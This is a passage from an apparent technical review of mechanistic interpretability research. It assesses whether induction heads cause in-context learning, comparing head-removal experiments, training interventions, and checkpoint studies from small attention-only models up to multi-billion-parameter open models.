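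The models with snippets also predicted ordinary text less well. Their higher perplexity corresponds to an extra loss of about 0.17 nats in the smallest model, 0.11 in the middle one and 0.06 in the largest. Sabry and Belz reported only overall perplexity, so their study doesn't show how the snippets affected the in-context learning score.

They interpret the head removals to mean that ordinary training makes a model depend on a few induction heads, while training with snippets produces more redundant ones. The results at 1 billion parameters give this some support. Removing the chosen heads reduced performance by about 3.9 percentage points in the ordinary model and 2.2 in the forward-snippet model, and removing the same number of random heads reduced it much less in both. But the snippet models had fewer heads with a positive induction score at this size, so the removals may have affected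 them less because they had less induction to begin with.

The smaller models provide weaker evidence. At 0.13 billion parameters, removing random heads raised the ordinary model's accuracy by 17%, nearly as large a change as removing induction heads caused. Scrambling the answers in the examples also did no harm at that size, which suggests that the smallest models were barely learning from the examples.

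### Which causal accounts the results favor

HAPAX favors the account in which the in-context learning score mostly measures copying. As that account predicted, the score stayed low while abstractive tasks developed normally. Avoidance exaggerates the fall in the score, but the ordinary model's score alone also supports this account.

The same result supports the direct account, at least for the score, because the jump occurs on tokens that induction heads can predict. Both accounts can be true, since induction heads could cause most of the jump even if it mainly reflects copying.

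HAPAX counts against a shared cause as the main explanation of the jump. If learning to compose layers had enabled several important uses of distant text at once, the ordinary model's score should also have jumped on tokens that copying can't predict. A shared cause could still have produced other mechanisms that help predict the same repeated tokens as induction heads, and this measurement wouldn't detect them.

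The HAPAX models learned abstractive tasks at the usual point in training, without an abrupt formation of strong induction heads. This is evidence against the strongest form of the prerequisite account, in which those tasks can develop only after such heads have formed abruptly. A weaker form remains possible, because the models kept their previous-token heads and some prefix matching, and even a little of either might be enough for later mechanisms to build on.

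Patterning's loss curves are consistent with induction heads improving prediction when they form, but without the score or few-shot accuracy, the curves fit the direct account and the copying account equally well. They also don't rule out a shared cause, because the weighting changed previous-token heads at the same time.

Bi-Induct gives the copying account modest support at the two smaller sizes, where mixing in the snippets produced slightly more induction heads but little or no gain in few-shot accuracy. At 1 billion parameters, induction activity and accuracy on the short tasks both fell, as expected under the direct account, although training on less ordinary text could have lowered both. The head removals also support a direct contribution, mainly on a set of tasks where more than half the answers can be copied from the prompt.

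## From small attention-only models to large models

Olsson and colleagues ultimately wanted to understand leading language models, which can have hundreds of layers, but they could run their most informative experiments only on models with six layers or fewer. Their evidence is therefore weakest for the largest models they studied, and later research has only partly made up for this.

### How the ratings fall with size

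Olsson and colleagues sorted their models into three groups. The small attention-only models and the small models with MLPs have one to six layers, while the large models have MLPs and up to 40 layers. An MLP can combine the outputs of different heads at a position in ways that addition can't.

The paper rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong in small attention-only models, but medium in small models with MLPs and in large models. It rates the evidence that they account for some in-context learning as strong in all small models and medium in large ones. For both claims, the evidence is causal only in small models.

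Each of these ratings comes from the best of six arguments, and the arguments get weaker or drop out as the models grow. Removing heads provides the causal ratings for small models but has no rating for large ones. The rating for the smeared-key experiment falls from medium to weak. Working out the circuit from the weights is strong evidence that induction heads cause some in-context learning in small models, and medium evidence in large ones. For the claim that they cause most of it, this argument is rated weak in attention-only models and has no rating elsewhere. Two arguments apply only to large models: some induction heads there do more than literal copying (rated "plausibility"), and large models resemble small ones (rated "analogy").

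Only the timing evidence has a medium rating for the claim that induction heads contribute most of the in-context learning in large models, and that evidence comes from the models with the fewest training snapshots.

### What removing heads can settle

Removing heads is most informative in attention-only models because their output is easy to divide among the heads. Apart from a final rescaling, the logits at position $i$ are a sum:

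$$\text{logits}_i = W_U\,x_i + \sum_h W_U\,r_i^{h}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for the current token, $r_i^h$ is what head $h$ adds at that position, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can't improve with context, and all in-context learning must come through the heads. If the attention patterns stay fixed, removing a head subtracts every contribution that passes through it.

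MLPs make the results harder to interpret. Suppose an MLP's output is $\min(1, a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are signals from two heads and both equal 1. Removing either head leaves the output at 1, so each appears useless, but removing both lowers it to 0. Olsson and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which an unimportant head appears important because removing it shifts an MLP's input enough to disrupt its neurons. In their six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others, and they couldn't explain why.

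In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) compared attention heads with MLPs in eight small open models. He removed the head with the highest induction score and, separately, the whole MLP in the same layer, and measured how much each removal reduced the benefit of context on a synthetic copying task. Removing the MLP reduced this benefit more in five of the eight models. This shows that counting heads alone leaves out something the models need, although the MLP may only process what the heads pass on rather than do the copying itself.

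Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from models in the full-scale series because doing so would have taken too much compute. They would have had to test every head on 10,000 excerpts at every snapshot, and they estimated that the compute required grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. By that rule, a model 1,000 times as large needs 10,000 times as much compute. The difference within their series is larger because the number of heads rises from 32 in the smallest model to 1,600 in the largest. Testing 50 times as many heads in a model 1,000 times as large would take about 50,000 times as much compute.

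### What "the same window" means in the full-scale series

The table lists the six full-scale models by size, not counting embeddings. Its last column counts the pairs of heads in different layers.

| Parameters | Layers | Heads | Pairs of heads that could compose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 4 | 32 | 384 |
| 42 million | 6 | 72 | 2,160 |
| 200 million | 10 | 200 | 18,000 |
| 810 million | 16 | 512 | 122,880 |
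| 2.7 billion | 24 | 1,152 | 635,904 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 1,600 | 1,248,000 |

Besides being larger than the small models, these models trained on an improved version of the dataset and have some local heads, which can attend only to tokens within a fixed distance.

The researchers saved these models only when the step count doubled, so there are no snapshots between 2.15 billion tokens (step $2^{11}$) and about 4.3 billion. The gap is longer in the two largest models. By comparison, a small model has about 40 snapshots over a stretch of 2.15 billion tokens.

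When a large model's prefix-matching scores and in-context learning score both jump "in the same window", we know little more than that they jumped between the same two snapshots, possibly about 2 billion tokens apart. If the phase change instead ran from 1 to 3 billion tokens, the snapshot at 2.15 billion would fall partway through it and could show that both changes were under way, but not which began first.

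Such wide gaps between snapshots also make coincidences more likely. Suppose we know only that each change happened between 1 and 8 billion tokens, a range of three doublings. If the changes were unrelated and equally likely to fall in any of the three, they would fall in the same one a third of the time. The sparse snapshots also make it hard to judge how abrupt the changes are, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, because a steady rise over 2 billion tokens would look like a jump.

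The six-layer full-scale model has the same width and number of heads per layer as the small six-layer model with MLPs. Researchers could run a useful check on the existing data by keeping only the small model's snapshots at doubling steps and seeing how much of its timing evidence remains.

### The continuity argument and its main rival

Olsson and colleagues extend their case to large models by arguing from continuity with smaller ones. Every model with more than one layer goes through a phase change and forms induction heads. The in-context learning score is about the same across these models before the change, and about the same across them afterwards. If a different mechanism took over at some size, they ask where this happened and why none of their measurements show it. They also warn against extrapolating across many orders of magnitude.

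Later work supports the view that induction heads form at similar points in training in small and large models. Aoyama and colleagues found no detectable effect of model size on this timing, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that models of different sizes in the open Pythia family tend to develop abilities after the same number of tokens. But as with the small models, shared timing doesn't establish that induction heads cause in-context learning, because a common training setup could make induction heads and other mechanisms develop at the same time at every size.

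Olsson and colleagues also found that the location of induction heads changes with model size. In the small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer, so their output goes directly into the prediction. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they form more often in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most form in the first half of the network. Many later layers can then process what these heads retrieve, so the heads may have a different role even if they score the same on repeated random tokens.

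The main rival explanation is the shared-cause account, because larger models can contain many more composed heads that could form during the same phase change. An ordinary two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs of heads that could compose, while the 13-billion-parameter model has about 1.25 million. Above some size, the other composed heads could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

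Induction heads remain few as models grow. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a companion to Xu's study of training, found induction circuits of 3 to 11 heads in five models, the largest of which uses a billion parameters per token. The circuit included 11 of the 384 heads in Pythia 410M and 3 of the 256 in OLMo 1B. The exact counts depend on the cutoff, but they don't grow in proportion to the total number of heads.

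However, many of the remaining heads don't seem to retrieve anything from the text. In the three fully trained models that Xu followed, between 52% and 81% of all heads attend mainly to the first token. This seems to leave less room for rival mechanisms than the raw count suggests, but it may not apply to the phase change, when these heads could still have been doing something else. In the two models where Xu could compare the dates, most of them started attending mainly to the first token only after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens as induction heads took to form.

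A few heads could also contribute a lot to in-context learning if each does more than copy exact sequences. Olsson and colleagues tested one head in their largest model on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The first word is a month or a color, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the number labels the combination. About 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines in the right category, compared with about 25% if it were spread evenly across the four categories. The head also met their definition of an induction head, with a prefix-matching score of 0.94 and a copying score of 0.69, so one head can do both exact copying and this looser matching. But the researchers chose this head for its interesting behavior, and they didn't measure how much such behavior adds to in-context learning overall.

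### A score that stays at 0.4 nats

After the phase change, the in-context learning score is about 0.4 nats in all of these models, from those with two layers to those with 13 billion parameters. To check whether this similarity depended on the choice of tokens 50 and 500, Olsson and colleagues also compared the loss at token 8,192, the last in the context, with the loss at various earlier positions. The differences between models remained small. By some of these measures, the small models gained slightly more from context than the large ones.

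At first this looks like strong support for continuity, because the same mechanism should produce the same gain. A similar gain across models is especially plausible if the score mostly reflects copying. How often names and phrases recur depends on the text, so any model that can copy them reliably should gain a similar amount.

But the score can come from different sources in different models, just as its sources can change during training. In an invented example, a small model might gain 0.35 nats from copying and 0.05 from everything else, while a large model that already knows many of the names might gain 0.2 from copying and 0.2 from mechanisms that the small model lacks. Both would score 0.4. The score also doesn't track few-shot ability, which grows with size. In Sabry and Belz's ordinary models, for example, accuracy on short few-shot tasks rose from 5.3% at 0.13 billion parameters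 to 20.0% at 1 billion. Because the score doesn't change across a thousandfold increase in size, it is poorly suited to detecting what is new in large models.

Large models differ from small ones in the scores of a few individual heads, which match prefixes but suppress copying and appear only in the full-scale models with more than 16 layers. These heads may keep the model from copying too confidently when a repeated word has several plausible continuations, though no one has tested this explanation on them.

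These suppressing heads are a small exception to the claim that nothing visible changes with size. They also make induction heads harder to count in large models, because Xu and Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by attention alone, which can't distinguish a head that copies from one that suppresses copying. Removing both kinds together could make induction heads look less important than they are, since the effects would partly cancel.

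### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt provide the most direct evidence about how the mechanism changes with model size and training. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task that a few-shot prompt demonstrates.

To identify them, the researchers first averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, such as naming capitals. They then gave the model prompts with the answers shuffled, so that Japan might come with Lima and Peru with Paris. They replaced the head's output on these prompts with its average from the correct ones and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer:

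$$S_{\text{FV}} = f(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head's output replaced}) - f(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}),$$

where $f$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$. A head with a high score can supply the task even when the examples don't show it. The researchers averaged these scores over 37 tasks and took the top 2% of heads in each model. In seven of 12 models, this group had no heads in common with the top 2% for induction, and the overlap in the others was 5–15%.

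They then examined seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens) in all of them, and function-vector heads near step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared. Both few-shot accuracy and the function-vector scores kept rising through the rest of training.

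Eight snapshots can't show whether few-shot accuracy or induction heads came first. Even the full set of Pythia snapshots wouldn't help much, because those nearest the change are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 (1.07, 2.10 and 4.19 billion tokens). That is almost the same spacing as in Olsson and colleagues' full-scale series. The delay before function-vector heads appear is much longer, so this problem doesn't affect it.

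When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from the trained models, the effect on few-shot accuracy depended on model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing induction heads had a similar effect to removing function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered it a lot.

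In the models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the in-context learning score more than removing function-vector heads did, but the difference shrank as the models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type had little effect on the score compared with removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with Olsson and colleagues' finding that removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced the score. The two studies removed heads differently. Yin and Steinhardt replaced each head's output with its average on few-shot tasks, while Olsson and colleagues set it to zero and held the attention patterns fixed. Still, induction heads mattered less as models grew, which counts against extending the small-model results to the largest models.

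Some heads also seem to change type. Many of the heads with high function-vector scores at the end of training had high induction scores early on, around when other induction heads formed. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and that function-vector heads replace them because they are better at few-shot tasks.

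This fits the prerequisite account, but the lack of changes in the other direction is weaker evidence than it seems. Function-vector scores are low in every head until about step 16,000, so before then no head has a high score to lose. The scores may also rise late for another reason. A head's score depends on the model producing the right answer, so a head could carry the task of naming capitals long before the model knows enough capitals for the head's score to rise.

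Yin and Steinhardt also consider that these heads might perform induction and something else, so that their induction scores fall because their attention is divided among more uses. The researchers think this is less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. The first interpretation has a problem too, because some function-vector heads never had high induction scores and so can't have developed from induction heads.

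A head's change of role also doesn't show that the first role was necessary. Perhaps a head in the middle layers that already attends to useful earlier tokens is a convenient place for a new mechanism to develop. Testing this requires suppressing induction during training, as Yin and Steinhardt suggest. HAPAX comes close to this test. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that HAPAX models, including one with 2.8 billion parameters, learned abstractive tasks despite copying poorly. Induction heads may therefore make function-vector heads easier to form, but the evidence that induction heads are required is weak.

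### Comparing models with each other

Another approach is to test whether finished models with stronger induction heads benefit more from context. Saldaña Ulloa did this with his eight models, which range from 70 million to 410 million parameters. The rank correlation between a model's highest induction score and its gain from context was 0.57. With only eight models, this isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.139$).

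The correlation also depends heavily on two of the eight models. Pythia-70M has the lowest induction score and the smallest gain, and Pythia-160M has the highest score and the largest gain. For the other six, the published figures give a rank correlation of about −0.03.

Even a strong correlation would have been limited evidence. The gain comes from copying synthetic sequences, which is close to the definition of an induction head, and the study measured neither few-shot accuracy nor the in-context learning score on ordinary text. The highest induction score in each of the eight models was also between 0.87 and 0.98. Since every model has at least one very good induction head, the small differences between models can't show much about what the heads contribute.

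### Checkpoint studies of larger open models

Apparently, no one has published a test of whether induction heads and the in-context learning score rise together at the scale of current leading models. The 13-billion-parameter model from 2022 seems to be the largest in which anyone has tracked both from the start of training, and its snapshots are too sparse to settle the question. The paper on KV shifting attention covers models with up to 19 billion parameters but includes no measurements from early in training.

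Several studies from 2025 and 2026 follow open models through training, but most take their first snapshot too late or space their snapshots too widely to capture the phase change. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the first snapshot comes after 21 billion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and after 42 billion for the 7-billion-parameter one. Both models could already copy a repeated label from the prompt at that point. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) includes a 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model but samples it roughly every 20 billion tokens, which is eight times the length of the phase change. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tracks prefix-matching and function-vector scores in models with up to 3 billion parameters, but it reports that its regular snapshots can't show when induction heads first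 form.

The date of the first available snapshot can also be mistaken for the date an induction circuit formed. Xu reported an induction circuit at 20 billion tokens in OLMoE, a model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, but no earlier snapshot of this model is public. The date of 23 billion tokens for OLMo 1B is more informative, because Xu also examined that model at 2 billion and 10 billion tokens. That date is much later than the phase change in Anthropic's models. This may be partly because Xu used a strict cutoff, which weaker induction heads could have failed to meet earlier in training.

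*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) plots two kinds of induction head over training in OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, one that copies individual tokens and one that copies whole concepts. The separate curves are relevant to the rival explanation because concept-copying heads may plausibly be another mechanism that forms at the same time. To test that explanation, researchers would also need the in-context learning score at the same snapshots, and many more snapshots around the phase change.

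These studies are more informative about what happens after the phase change. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the 1-billion-parameter model copied repeated labels from the first snapshot. Between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens, it learned not to copy when no label in the prompt had appeared twice, and it learned to choose a label by the item's class last. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) examined 45 snapshots of one OLMo-2 training run. The number of retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, stayed at about 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens and then rose abruptly to between 300 and 449. Because this is a single run, its data or schedule could have caused the rise.

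*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which copying and combining information lead to different answers. Each prompt defined endings for made-up words, showed three of the four possible combinations and asked for the fourth. Early in training, OLMo-2-7B's preference depended mainly on the most similar example. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, it came to depend more on the requested combination, but accuracy passed chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens.

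In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues continued training a 360-million-parameter model while penalizing the attention of ten heads that favored the copied answer. The heads largely stopped attending to the ending they had been copying, but the model still never produced the right combination. So in this task, copying wasn't hiding an ability the model already had.

The late development of these abilities is evidence against the simplest version of the rival explanation, in which all composed heads form together in the phase change. It also makes induction heads less likely to account for most uses of context in a fully trained large model. Neither conclusion shows how much of the original jump in a large model comes from induction heads.

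The missing measurement would require fairly modest storage and computation. Saving a 13-billion-parameter model every 50 million tokens through the first 5 billion would produce 100 snapshots. At two bytes per parameter, each would occupy about 26 gigabytes, so all 100 would take about 2.6 terabytes. Measuring the in-context learning score on 10,000 excerpts of 512 tokens at every snapshot would require processing about 0.5 billion tokens, a tenth of the number used in training up to that point. It would also skip the weight updates, which take more computation than processing the text.
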